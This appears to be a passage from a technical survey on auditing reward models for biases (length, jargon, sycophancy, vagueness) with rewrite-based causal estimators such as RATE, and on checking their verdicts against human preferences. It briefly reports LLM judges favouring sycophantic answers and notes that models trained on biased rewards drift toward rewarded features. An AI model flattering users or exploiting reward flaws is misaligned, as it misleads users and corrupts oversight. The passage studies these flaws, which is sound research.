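An average over a stated mix of versions can still be useful, as it was for the patient who could not choose a surgeon. But training would change the mix, so the average of 0.25 would be a poor guide to what the trained model does. A language model trained against this reward model would earn more reward by adding facts and less by padding. Under the formula for the optimal model, training multiplies the odds of facts relative to padding by $e^{1.1/\beta}$, which is about 3 at $\beta = 1$ and $e^{55}$ at $\beta = 0.02$, the value Lamparth and colleagues used.

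Auditors can fix this by specifying which version of the attribute they want to test. Reber and colleagues point out that the instructions "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information or clarification" produce different rewrites, and so measure different attributes. They recommend reading the rewrites and revising the instruction until it produces the intended change. An auditor who cares about several versions can test each separately. The instruction still has to be specific when the rewriter is more capable, because a vague one would leave the rewriter to pick the version.

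A narrower definition also moves the boundary between $w$ and $z$. If the auditor defines detail as relevant facts, padding no longer counts as detail and becomes a collateral change, which a careful rewriter can leave out.

### Changes the rewriter could have avoided

Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when it rewrote a text, whatever attribute they told it to change. The attributes didn't require this, since an editor can make a misspelled review more positive without fixing the misspellings. The text that would score $R(w',z)$ is therefore possible, but the rewriter failed to produce it.

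A better rewriter, stricter instructions, or a check that discards careless edits would help here. Rewriting twice can cancel the changes that a rewriter makes in both directions. Some researchers acknowledge the risk and accept it. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) describes edits such as making a text angrier while preserving everything else, and notes that bias in the generated text can affect whether such an edit isolates the intended variable.

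For some attributes, a simple program can replace the rewriter. For example, it could swap "male" for "female" in a medical prompt and leave every other word untouched. This prevents careless edits, but it does not guarantee that only one property changes. *Compared to What?* (2026) explains that a definite change in the words does not produce a definite change in how a language model interprets the prompt. A single substitution can also alter word frequencies and grammatical relationships that affect the output.

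### Changes that come with the attribute

Even a perfect rewriter could not avoid some collateral changes. Adding information to an answer normally makes it longer. Hu and colleagues measured the information in GPT-4's answers and found that it rose with the word count. Making text polite also tends to lengthen it. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) describes using a language model to make prompts polite without changing their other properties, and names length as an inherent exception. In one example, "Write a critique" became "Could you please write a critique".

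The auditor could require a fixed length, but the rewriter would then have to cut something else. In the chemtrails example, the rewriter could have replaced the refusal with the suggestion of professional help instead of adding the suggestion after it.

It is also hard to keep film reviews coherent when editing them. In the data that Reber and colleagues used, one reviewer gave a film "a 2 instead of a 1" and called it without a doubt the worst movie. When asked for a positive version, GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" and left the rating alone. This edit is nearly minimal, but it makes the review contradict itself. A positive version could be coherent only if it also changed the rating, which would alter a fact.

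When no such text exists, $R(w',z)$ is undefined, so the auditor cannot calculate the split and has to ask a different question. Total cholesterol posed the same problem.

An auditor can measure the combined effect of the changes and label it as such, for instance as the effect of adding information together with the length it takes. That may be enough for a developer who expects the two to occur together in training. The estimate would not justify a penalty on length, since it does not show that length contributed to the effect.

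An auditor can also compare two edits with each other. If one rewriter adds 40 words of facts to a completion and another adds 40 words of padding to the same completion, the two texts have the same length. The difference between their scores is the effect of facts compared with padding at that length. This is narrower than the effect of information as such, but an auditor can measure it.

Estimating the effect of length separately and subtracting it works only if length and information do not interact. It also requires a way to add length alone. The obvious way is padding, but a reward model may give padded text a lower score for reasons other than its length, in which case the subtraction would remove the wrong amount.

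To match on length, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, up to 1,000 words, and compared each test answer with a reference from its own band. The win rate of the detailed answers fell from 65.8% to 55.4%, which removed about two-thirds of their lead over 50%. The win rate of the concise answers rose from 16.0% to 28.4%. These changes can't be attributed to length alone. The longer references were real answers and probably contained more information, so matching on length also matched partly on information.

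### Research on text as a treatment

Social scientists faced these problems before anyone audited a reward model, because they wanted to know how the wording of a speech or a complaint affects the people who read it. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) argued that nearly all causal claims about text depend on a simplified representation of it, such as a set of topics. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020), an early attempt to estimate the effects of properties such as politeness from existing documents, began by clarifying what such an effect means.

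Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, divide a text into focal language, which carries the property under study, and non-focal language, which is everything else. The natural effect of humor in film scripts, for example, includes the effect of the optimism that tends to accompany it. The isolated effect compares humorous and humorless scripts after giving both groups the same distribution of non-focal language. If $P^*$ is that distribution, the isolated effect in the notation used here is

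$$\tau^* = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P^*}\big[R(w',z) - R(w,z)\big]$$

The researcher has to choose $P^*$, and when attributes interact, this choice changes the isolated effect. In the example with sources and formatting, the isolated effect of a source is 0.5 if all the answers are untidy, 1.3 if all are tidy, and 0.9 if half are tidy. A claim about an attribute's effect with everything else equal is therefore incomplete unless it specifies $P^*$.

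Estimating this effect from existing texts requires a numerical summary of the non-focal language. The summary must be detailed enough to capture the properties that affect the outcome, a concern Lin and colleagues call fidelity. But a detailed summary may also reveal whether a text has the focal property, and then texts with the property can't be matched to comparable texts without it. They call this second concern overlap.

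They tested their method on Amazon reviews, with an artificial outcome built from ten categories of words. As they increased the number of other categories in the summary from two to nine, the estimates approached the true effects. A test on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, which they compared with a clinical trial, was less conclusive. Most of their summaries gave an estimate in the right direction, but every 95% confidence interval included both the trial's result and zero.

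Neubrander and colleagues derive a limit on how much overlap can remain. If the best possible classifier is wrong about the property in a fraction $e$ of documents, then at most a fraction $e/\alpha$ of them can have a probability between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ of having the property. With an error rate of 1%, no more than 10% of the documents can fall between 0.1 and 0.9. The rest have almost no counterparts with the opposite value of the property. To solve this, they hide the words that define the property before summarizing the text, so "I loved this book!" becomes a sentence with a gap in place of "loved". This works best when a word list defines the property. For politeness or confidence, the researcher must first identify the cues that express them.

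Editing avoids part of this problem because an auditor can have the missing document written. This fails only when the document is impossible to write because changing the attribute necessarily changes something else.

Generating the texts does not make the comparison clean, however. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, produced texts by adjusting a language model's internal features and warn that this is rarely "surgical". They prove that a simple difference in averages is correct if the other properties of the texts have the same distribution in both groups. They consider this unrealistic in practice, so they also bound the error that remains after adjustment. If the expected outcome changes by at most $L$ for each unit of difference in the other properties, and the groups still differ by at most $\delta$, then

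$$|\text{bias}| \le 2L\delta$$

A rewriter that makes smaller collateral changes reduces $\delta$, and halving $\delta$ halves the bound. But $\delta$ cannot reach zero for an attribute that always adds length. An auditor also doesn't know $L$ in advance, and a small change could shift the reward a lot if the reward model is sensitive to it.

Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, use the example of how a formal style in course descriptions affects enrollment. To isolate this effect, they would hold fixed a "remainder" that contains every other property of the description, such as its facts, length and directness. Recording all of these is impractical, so they consider a remainder that contains only the content. This gives the right answer if, among descriptions with the same content, the formal ones do not differ systematically in length, directness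 or anything else. If the formal ones do differ, the researcher estimates the effect of what they call a "bundled policy", in which other properties change along with formality.

Even when the condition holds, it holds only for groups of texts. The formal and informal descriptions have the same mix of lengths, but a given formal description may not match a given informal one in length. Likewise, an audit can get the average right even if many of its edited pairs are flawed, as long as the flaws balance out. Such an audit should report the average and not use single pairs as evidence of what the reward model rewards.

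Holding content fixed also requires measuring it separately from style, which the available tools do badly. Wibisono and Wang tested two published methods that convert a text into numbers meant to capture its style. They used simple reviews in which the adjective was the style and the item reviewed was the content. A classifier given only the style numbers could tell whether a review was about food or drink with 97% accuracy for one method and 96% for the other. An auditor who used such numbers to confirm that a rewriter had changed only the style could mistake a change of subject for a change of style.

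A companion paper, *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026), suggests a more direct check. It presents a way to search for the feature of a text that a treatment changes most. The main example of a treatment is an AI tool that helps doctors write clinical notes. An auditor could treat the rewriter as the treatment and search for whatever it changes most. The search would often find the target attribute, so the auditor would have to exclude that attribute to see the largest unintended change. This could reveal that the rewriter also fixes typos, for example, but the auditor would still need the reward model's scores to learn whether that matters.

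## Experiments with a known answer: rewriting twice

The true effect of an attribute on a real reward model is unknown, so nobody can check an audit's result against it. Researchers can instead set up a case in which they know the effect beforehand and see whether a method finds it. Reber and colleagues did this for RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), which compares two rewritten texts instead of comparing a rewrite with the original.

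GPT-4o, the rewriter used in RATE, tends to fix typos and tidy the formatting whatever attribute it has to change. When an auditor compares an original with its rewrite, only the rewrite has been tidied. RATE therefore has GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite, returning the attribute to its original value, and compares the two rewritten texts. Both have been tidied, so the effect of the tidying should cancel when the auditor subtracts one score from the other.

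### Three estimators

Suppose each completion $y$ has a label $w$, which is 1 if it has the target attribute and 0 if it does not. The naive estimator is the difference between the two groups' average scores.

The other two estimators need a rewriter. Let $y'$ be the rewriter's version of $y$ with the attribute switched, and $y''$ its version of $y'$ with the attribute switched back. The single-rewrite estimator compares each completion with its rewrite:

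$$\hat\tau_{\text{single}} = \begin{cases} r(x,y) - r(x,y') & \text{if } w=1\\ r(x,y') - r(x,y) & \text{if } w=0 \end{cases}$$

The double-rewrite estimator replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{double}} = \begin{cases} r(x,y'') - r(x,y') & \text{if } w=1\\ r(x,y') - r(x,y'') & \text{if } w=0 \end{cases}$$

The full procedure has four steps.

1. The auditor labels every completion, by hand or with a classifier.
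2. The rewriter switches the attribute, under an instruction to change nothing else, and then switches it back.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites. The auditor subtracts the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
4. The auditor averages the differences separately for completions that originally had the attribute and for those that lacked it. Weighting the two averages by group size gives the average treatment effect.

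Reber and colleagues spent about $60 rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice. The procedure also works for an LLM judge that compares two completions without scoring them. The auditor shows the judge the two rewrites and averages its verdicts.

### What the theorem assumes and proves

So far $z$ has stood for everything about a text except the target attribute. Reber and colleagues split this into a part that the rewriter preserves, such as topic and language, and a part that it may change, such as punctuation and word choice. From here on, $z$ is only the preserved part, and $\xi$ is the part that may change.

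They assume, first, that the score is a sum in which $\xi$ has a term of its own:

$$r(x,y) = f(x,w,z) + g(x,\xi)$$

Under this assumption, the attribute's effect can depend on the topic. For instance, a warm tone could matter more in a letter of condolence than in a recipe. But the effect cannot depend on anything else the rewriter changes.

The second assumption is that the rewriter leaves $z$ unchanged and replaces $\xi$ with a random draw from a fixed distribution. That distribution can't depend on the starting text or on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the attribute.

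The proof is short. Take a completion that has the attribute. The first rewrite removes it and scores $f(x,0,z) + g(x,\xi')$. The second restores it and scores $f(x,1,z) + g(x,\xi'')$. The difference is

$$\big[f(x,1,z) - f(x,0,z)\big] + \big[g(x,\xi'') - g(x,\xi')\big]$$

The second bracket averages to zero because $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ come from the same distribution. The first bracket is the effect of the attribute on the original text, since the original's $g(x,\xi)$ would add the same amount with or without the attribute. The same argument covers completions that start without the attribute. By the theorem, the double-rewrite estimates are correct on average, and their typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of completions.

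If tidying raises the score by $c$ on average, the single-rewrite estimate is too high by $c$ for completions that lacked the attribute and too low by $c$ for those that had it. When the two groups are the same size and equally untidy, these errors cancel, so the overall estimate can look right even though both group estimates are wrong.

Reber and colleagues call their conditions "merely sufficient". The subtraction requires only that the side changes affect the rewards of both rewritten texts by the same amount on average.

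When the attribute interacts with the tidying, double rewriting still measures the attribute's effect, but on tidy text. In the earlier invented example, suppose the rewriter adds a source to the untidy answer and also tidies it. The first rewrite scores 2.5, and the second, which is tidy but has no source, scores 1.2. The estimated effect of a source is therefore 1.3, although adding one to the original without tidying it would raise the score by only 0.5. The effect on tidy text may be more useful for an audit, because most of the text that reward models score in training comes from language models and is already tidy.

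### Planted typos

In the first test, the target attribute is whether an IMDB film review begins with a vowel. This should not affect a reward model's score, so the correct effect is about zero. Reber and colleagues added typos to reviews, and GPT-4o would partly correct them while changing the opening.

Their worked example begins with a vowel and scores −7.6. The first rewrite begins with a consonant and scores −5.6. The second begins with a vowel again and also scores −5.6. The two estimates are

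$$\hat\tau_{\text{single}} = -7.6 - (-5.6) = -2.0, \qquad \hat\tau_{\text{double}} = -5.6 - (-5.6) = 0$$

An auditor who relied on the single rewrite would conclude that opening with a vowel costs two points, when the typos were responsible.

One review, reproduced in full in the appendix, begins "I would have enjoyed this moive" and has misspellings throughout. GPT-4o rearranged the first sentence to begin with "Had" and corrected its typos, but left the rest unchanged, including misspellings such as "ealry" and "adn". The second rewrite changed "Had" to "If" and again left the rest unchanged. ArmoRM, an open reward model that scores on a much smaller scale, gave the original 0.0520, the first rewrite 0.0618 and the second 0.0620. The single-rewrite estimate is therefore −0.0098 and the double-rewrite estimate 0.0002.

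In the eleven examples printed in the appendix, only the four reviews that begin with a vowel contain scrambled words. For those four, the single-rewrite estimates average −0.018 and the double-rewrite estimates average 0.0001. In two of them, GPT-4o corrected the spelling but left a vowel at the start, so an auditor should also check that the rewriter changed the attribute.

Strictly speaking, the full review breaks the second assumption, because the typos left in each rewrite depend on the typos in the original. The estimate survives because both rewrites contain the same leftover typos. It would suffer if each pass corrected some of what remained. Suppose the original has $k$ typos that cost $d$ points each, and every pass fixes a share $q$ of those still in the text. The sizes of the two errors are then

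$$\text{single: } dkq, \qquad \text{double: } dkq(1-q)$$

If the rewriter fixes a fraction $q$ of the typos on each pass, double rewriting leaves a fraction $1-q$ of the single-rewrite error. This is a tenth of the error when the rewriter fixes 90% of the typos each time, and half when it fixes 50%. The method therefore works better with a rewriter that fixes nearly all the typos at once, or none, than with one that fixes a few more on each pass.

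### A classifier that should ignore length

The second test uses a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model, in place of a reward model. It gives a higher "reward" to reviews it rates as more positive. The classifier is very accurate, so Reber and colleagues assume that length has almost no effect on its output.

They built eleven datasets of about 9,150 IMDB reviews each. Half the reviews in every dataset are long and half are positive, but the overlap varies. In the first dataset 50% of the positive reviews are long, and in the last all of them are. If length truly has no effect, and $\bar r$ is a group's average score, a share $\rho$ of long reviews among the positive ones should give

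$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} \approx (2\rho - 1)\,(\bar r_{\text{positive}} - \bar r_{\text{negative}})$$

At $\rho = 0.75$ the naive estimator attributes half of the gap between positive and negative reviews to length, and at $\rho = 1$ all of it. In the experiment, the naive estimate did rise as the overlap grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

A third experiment measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, using 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, complexity and other qualities. As Reber and colleagues made helpful answers increasingly likely to be complex, the naive estimate rose again. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, and those from double rewriting varied less.

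This is weaker evidence than the first two tests, because nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM. A method that always returned the same wrong number would look steady. The true average could also move as the mix of answers changes, if helpfulness matters more in complex answers than in simple ones. The experiment shows that rewriting avoids the naive estimator's mistake, but not whether it introduces others.

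### Length bias in real reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied the method to ArmoRM, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 and a model that NCSOFT had designed to correct biases reported in FsfairX, including a preference for length. The naive estimator gave FsfairX a much larger length bias than double rewriting did. NCSOFT's model didn't have the remaining length bias, but it gave lower scores to complex text. ArmoRM had little length bias and didn't penalize complexity in the same way. This comparison is the basis for the suggestion that much of the length bias reported in reward models comes from naive evaluation.

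The second rewrite can change this result a great deal. The appendix gives ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The single-rewrite estimate favors the longer text in all eight and averages 0.019. The double-rewrite estimate favors it in five and averages 0.002. Eight answers are too few to establish the size of the effect.

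One answer, printed in full, explains why people shake their limbs after stretching. The original has about 71 words and scores 0.113. The longer version has about 117 words and scores 0.127, and the version that GPT-4o shortened again has about 56 words and scores 0.138. Length appears to add 0.013 points when the longer version is compared with the original, and to subtract 0.011 when it is compared with the twice-rewritten version. But the twice-rewritten version is more direct than the original and a fifth shorter, so the second comparison also covers a larger change in length.

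GPT-4o lengthened this answer mainly with phrases like "This phenomenon occurs" and "engaging in an action that", which add no information. The evidence suggests that reward models reward such wording much less than naive comparisons imply, but it doesn't show that they have no length bias. A reward model could give no credit for these phrases and still score long answers higher when they contain more facts, so the evidence doesn't conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that all ten reward models in their study scored detailed answers above ordinary ones. A language model trained against one of them might still produce longer answers by adding material.

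### Side changes that reverse

Double rewriting depends on the side changes appearing in both rewritten texts. Let $c_1$ be their average contribution to the score of the text with the attribute, and $c_0$ their contribution to the text without it. If the attribute's own effect is $\tau$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\tau_{\text{double}}] = \tau + (c_1 - c_0)$$

In a made-up example, a completion without the attribute scores 1.0, and adding only the attribute would raise the score by 0.2. The rewriter may also tidy the text, which would raise the score by 0.3, or add content, which would raise it by 0.5.

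| What else the rewriter does | Score after adding the attribute | Score after removing it again | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tidies the text, which stays tidy | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Adds content, then leaves it in | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Adds content, then removes it | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Tidies, adds content, then removes the content | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

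When the rewriter removes the content along with the attribute, double rewriting gives an estimate of 0.7 instead of 0.2. If the attribute had no effect, the estimate would still be 0.5. Starting from completions that already have the attribute and the content gives the same error, and a larger sample would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong figure.

The same would happen with the suggestion of professional help in the chemtrails refusal. A rewriter told to remove it would probably return to the five-word refusal, so the comparison would again be between a long, concerned text and a short, curt one.

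Reber and colleagues credit the statistician Nikolaos Ignatiadis with suggesting rewrites of rewrites as a check on whether the rewriter changes only the attribute. Comparing the original with the second rewrite catches tidying, because the text comes back with a different score (1.3 instead of 1.0 in the table). It misses content that the rewriter adds and then removes, because the text comes back exactly as it was. Comparing the first and second rewrites with each other, for example by counting their words, would be more informative, since any property that differs systematically between them has not canceled.

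Content added in the first rewrite sometimes remains after the second. In one HelpSteer example, the original answer is just the word "Drama". When asked to make it more complex, GPT-4o wrote about drama's "myriad forms and multifaceted expressions". When asked to simplify that version, it used plainer words but kept a full sentence about drama. Both rewrites therefore contained the elaboration, and the estimated effect of complexity shrank from −0.031 to −0.016.

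### When the second rewrite does not lead back

The method can also go wrong when the first rewrite removes something that the second can't restore. One HelpSteer answer listed five hit songs from the early 2000s with their chart positions. GPT-4o's less helpful version was "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When asked to make this more helpful, it wrote a friendlier introduction but listed no songs. ArmoRM scored the original at 0.102, the first rewrite at 0.059 and the second at 0.068. The estimated effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.043 with a single rewrite and 0.009 with a double rewrite.

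Here the lost content was what made the response helpful, so the second estimate misses most of the effect. Reber and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their rewriter didn't see the user's prompt, which makes such losses likely. In another example, GPT-4o reduced a summary of treatments for anxiety to "There are pills and talking." The second rewrite, which was supposed to be helpful, asked the user for more details.

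The appendix's random sample from HelpSteer includes seven answers that were helpful to begin with. Their single-rewrite estimates average 0.038, while their double-rewrite estimates average almost exactly zero. The sample is tiny, but it raises the possibility that double rewriting understates how much ArmoRM rewards helpfulness. If so, part of the gap between the naive and double-rewrite results for helpfulness may be an error in the new method.

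Second rewrites can also overshoot. A mildly positive answer about bouillabaisse was labeled negative, presumably because the labels allowed only two values. GPT-4o described the soup as "a wonderful example" of its kind in the first rewrite and "a disappointing example" in the second. The original and the two rewrites scored 0.100, 0.102 and 0.051, so the estimated effect of positive sentiment rose from 0.002 to 0.052 when the second rewrite replaced the original in the comparison. Reber and colleagues noticed a similar problem with a neutral question about folding clothes, which was rewritten to describe the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". They recommend using only datasets in which the attribute is consistently well defined.

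### Later evidence on the assumptions

Later work bears on these assumptions mostly indirectly, but some of it suggests that the quality of an edit depends on whether it adds or removes a behavior. He et al. had two LLM judges rate from 1 to 10 how well edits changed a requested behavior and little else, using 50 pairs of responses. When the rewriter had only a plain instruction, edits that added a behavior averaged 9.38 and 9.44 from the two judges, and edits that removed one averaged 7.97 and 8.43. Removing a behavior seems to disturb more of the text, although the two kinds of edit also started from different responses. The gap narrowed to about 0.3 points when the rewriter also received the passages that showed the behavior and the researchers dropped behaviors that didn't clearly distinguish the two responses.

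A requested change may also bring side changes with it. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rewrite texts to specified levels of reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary diversity and length. They measured how much of each text's movement was at right angles to the requested direction, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The best Llama model had a median of 0.718, so its median rewrite moved at about 46 degrees to the requested direction. Prompt engineering, including instructions to change nothing else, was ineffective.

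Chang and colleagues suspect that the models link properties that could in principle be changed separately. If a model lengthens a text whenever it makes it more formal and shortens it whenever it makes it less formal, the change in length reverses with the second rewrite, so double rewriting can't remove it. But their measure records only the size of the side changes, so it doesn't show how many reverse.

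The first and second rewrites also differ in how much they change. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, reports the normalized edit distance (roughly, the share of words that changed). It was 0.602 when models rewrote human text and 0.348 when they rewrote text they had written themselves from scratch. This supports comparing two rewrites, since the largest change in style happens when a model first rewrites human text. It also counts against the assumption that each rewrite makes a fresh set of unintended changes. That evidence is indirect, because text a model wrote from scratch only approximates a rewrite.

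Liu and colleagues use a related form of cancellation when they correct reward models. They record how rewrites in both directions change a reward model's internal activations, and reserve one number to represent whatever the rewrites have in common. Without the training term for this number, the average gain on a benchmark of stylistically misleading answers fell from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points, but one of the five reward models improved on all three benchmarks. A change that reverses with the attribute is not common to both directions, so this approach misses it, as double rewriting does.

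*VoirDire*, which concerns ways of combining the verdicts of several LLM judges, does not assume that errors cancel. It separates accidental changes to the quality under evaluation from other unintended changes, and bounds their combined effect. If $\rho_{\text{err}}$ is the size of the rewriting errors and $\lambda_\star$ the strength of the signal from the intended change, the error in the estimated directions of judge bias is at most

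$$\frac{2\rho_{\text{err}}}{\lambda_\star}$$

If rewriting errors are a tenth as large as the signal, the bound is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound covers changes whether or not they reverse, but it is useful only to an auditor who can estimate $\rho_{\text{err}}$.

### What double rewriting can remove

Double rewriting handles careless changes well. Corrected typos and tidier formatting usually persist through the second rewrite, so they affect both scores. But double rewriting only partly corrects for these changes if the rewriter is more careless in one direction than in the other.

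Rewriting twice normally doesn't cancel changes that no editor could avoid. If adding information always adds length, then removing the information also removes the length, and the double-rewrite estimate includes the effects of both information and length. A better rewriter would reverse its own edits more exactly, so less of this kind of change would cancel.

A second rewrite also doesn't settle what a vague instruction means. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that "Ambiguity in interventions is unavoidable in causal inference". In their complexity experiment, for example, GPT-4o rewrote a sentence about a football team that had "made a gift" to a children's charity. In the more complex version, the team had "bestowed a philanthropic gift". A text can also be complex because its ideas are demanding, but this comparison was between ornate and plain wording. The complexity penalty found in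 NCSOFT's model may therefore be a penalty on pompous prose.

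## Audits of suspected biases checked against human preferences

Even after two rewrites, an edited pair may differ in several ways, and the reward model's scores don't show which difference mattered. An auditor can learn more by asking people to compare the same two texts. If the reward model scores one text higher and most people prefer the other, the model has failed to match human preference on that pair, whatever the rewriter changed.

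In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences with human preferences on five attributes that they suspected the models of overvaluing: length, structure (mostly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

### Skew and disagreement

The researchers used 100 questions per attribute. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they chose questions about language-technology research, which call for specific answers. GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer twice to make the edited pair, as in RATE.

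Four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data, scored both versions. Three people also compared each pair, with the option of calling a tie, and the majority view counted as the human preference. Let $y_i^+$ be the version with more of the attribute and $y_i^-$ the version with less. The skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives $y_i^+$ the higher score:

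$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+) > r(x_i,y_i^-)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Let $H_i$ be 1 if the human majority prefers $y_i^+$ and 0 if not. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the majority disagree:

$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big|\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+) > r(x_i,y_i^-)\big] - H_i\,\Big|$$

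On average, the reward models gave the structured version the higher score in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Across all five attributes, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The disagreement rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, but about 15% for structure.

People preferred the structured versions about as often as the reward models did, so a high skew is not a fault in itself. The reward models did not favor jargon, but they still chose the jargon-heavy version far more often than people did (47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9%). If the two sets of choices were independent, those rates would produce disagreement on about 48% of pairs. The observed rate was slightly higher, so the reward models' scores gave no useful indication of which jargon-heavy answers people would accept.

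Bharadwaj and colleagues also showed the pairs to three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The judges picked the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people and slightly less than that for the reward models.

The human judges agreed with each other about as often as they would by chance. The paper's agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people choosing at random would score 75% on this measure, or about 71% if they also chose "tie" a third of the time. The judges scored 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. They preferred the shorter text overall, choosing the longer one in 33.7% of pairs, but they hardly agreed about which pairs were the exceptions. The overall difference between 60.1% and 33.7% is therefore more reliable than the disagreement rate for length, which depends on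 the verdict for each pair.

Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the judges in that case were three of the paper's authors, who knew the hypothesis and could probably recognize the vague version. This weakens the evidence for one of the two largest disagreements in the study.

### What the rewriter changed

The paper gives a sample pair for each attribute, all answering a question about the health benefits of exercise. The structure edit turns a sentence about heart health, bones and mood into a numbered list of the same three benefits, and the only unintended changes are small ones in wording.

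The length edit changes much more. The short version has ten words and names three benefits: better cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and less stress. The long version has 41 words. It adds jogging and cycling as examples, a recommended 30 minutes a day, a mention of resistance training and a link between stress and cortisol. It also replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification" and adds the hedge "may experience". GPT-4o was instructed to make the answer longer and change nothing else. A second rewrite that shortens the text would remove most of these additions, so they don't cancel out.

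The jargon sample replaces a plain remark about blood pressure and weight with one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". The new version is harder to read and also describes a mechanism the plain one didn't mention. In the sycophancy sample, GPT-4o adds praise for the user's "insightful question" but drops the statement that research supports the benefits. A reader could dislike the result because of the praise or because of the omission.

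The vagueness instruction directs GPT-4o both to make the answer more general and to touch on "a wider range of related aspects". In the exercise sample, a specific claim about visceral fat, inflammation and diabetes becomes four loose claims about weight, body composition, health and well-being. In a second sample, about research on clarification questions, the format also changes. The specific version discusses a few methods in prose, while the vague one has eight labelled points, from "Data Utilization" to "Ongoing Challenges". The same reward models chose structured text in 89.5% of pairs, so they may have scored this vague answer higher for its layout or breadth rather than its vagueness.

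### What disagreement on the same pair can show

A reward model and people judge the same two texts, so any disagreement between them stands even if the rewriter made unintended changes. A 39.4% disagreement rate between the reward models and the human majority on such pairs gives a developer good reason to distrust the scores for texts of this kind, although noise in the human verdicts may account for some of the disagreement.

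Naming the cause requires more. Suppose an edit changes several properties of a text, property $k$ by an amount $d_k$. Let $a_k$ be the weight the reward model gives to that property and $b_k$ the weight people give to it. If the effects simply add up, the model and people disagree when

$$\sum_k a_k d_k \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_k b_k d_k$$

have opposite signs. This shows that the two sets of weights differ, but not where. The invented numbers below describe a length edit like the one in the exercise sample.

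| Change in the longer version | Effect on the reward model | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Added facts | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Stiff, technical wording | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| More words as such | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +0.6 | −0.4 |

The reward model scores the longer text higher and people prefer the shorter one, although length affects neither choice. An auditor who labeled the pair by its editing instruction would report a length bias. If a developer then subtracted points for length, this would discourage the added facts, which people like, without making the reward model penalize stiff wording any more than before.

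Bundling changes in one edit can also hide a disagreement between the reward model and people. If the model overvalued one change and undervalued another, the two errors could cancel out and leave the model favoring the same text as people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues offer two further kinds of evidence that the named attributes are responsible. In 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the jargon-heavy answer 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The reward models could therefore have learned to favor these attributes from the data. The researchers also measured how strongly a difference in the attribute correlated with being preferred on the edited pairs, and found an average correlation of −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. But the rewriter added other things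 along with the attribute in those pairs, so this correlation also reflects all the changes together.

The structure result is the easiest to attribute to the intended change, since the sample edit changes little else, but it shows no conflict between reward models and people. For jargon, the difference between 47.5% and 20.9% probably involves the technical wording, though the study can't separate the effect of unfamiliar words from that of added content. The results for length and vagueness show that reward models and people react differently to GPT-4o's longer and vaguer rewrites, but not that length or vagueness is the reason.

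### Tests that leave less to a rewriter

*One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, tests five reward models, four of them recent and one an older model built on the language model DeBERTa. It mostly checks their scores against correct answers instead of human judgment. This has a similar advantage, because scoring a wrong answer above a right one is an error regardless of how else the two texts differ. Most of the tests avoid free rewriting.

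| Suspected bias | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A language model made correct maths solutions two to three times longer | The older model picked the correct solution more often when it was long, and the four newer ones less often |
| Against hedging | A fixed phrase of doubt before the answer | Accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average when the correct answer had the phrase |
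| Stated confidence | One word in a label: low, medium or high | The label a model scored highest was at best weakly related to whether it had picked the right answer (correlations from 0.00 to 0.35) |
| Answer order | The order of the options in the question | Accuracy differed by up to 37 points between first and last place |
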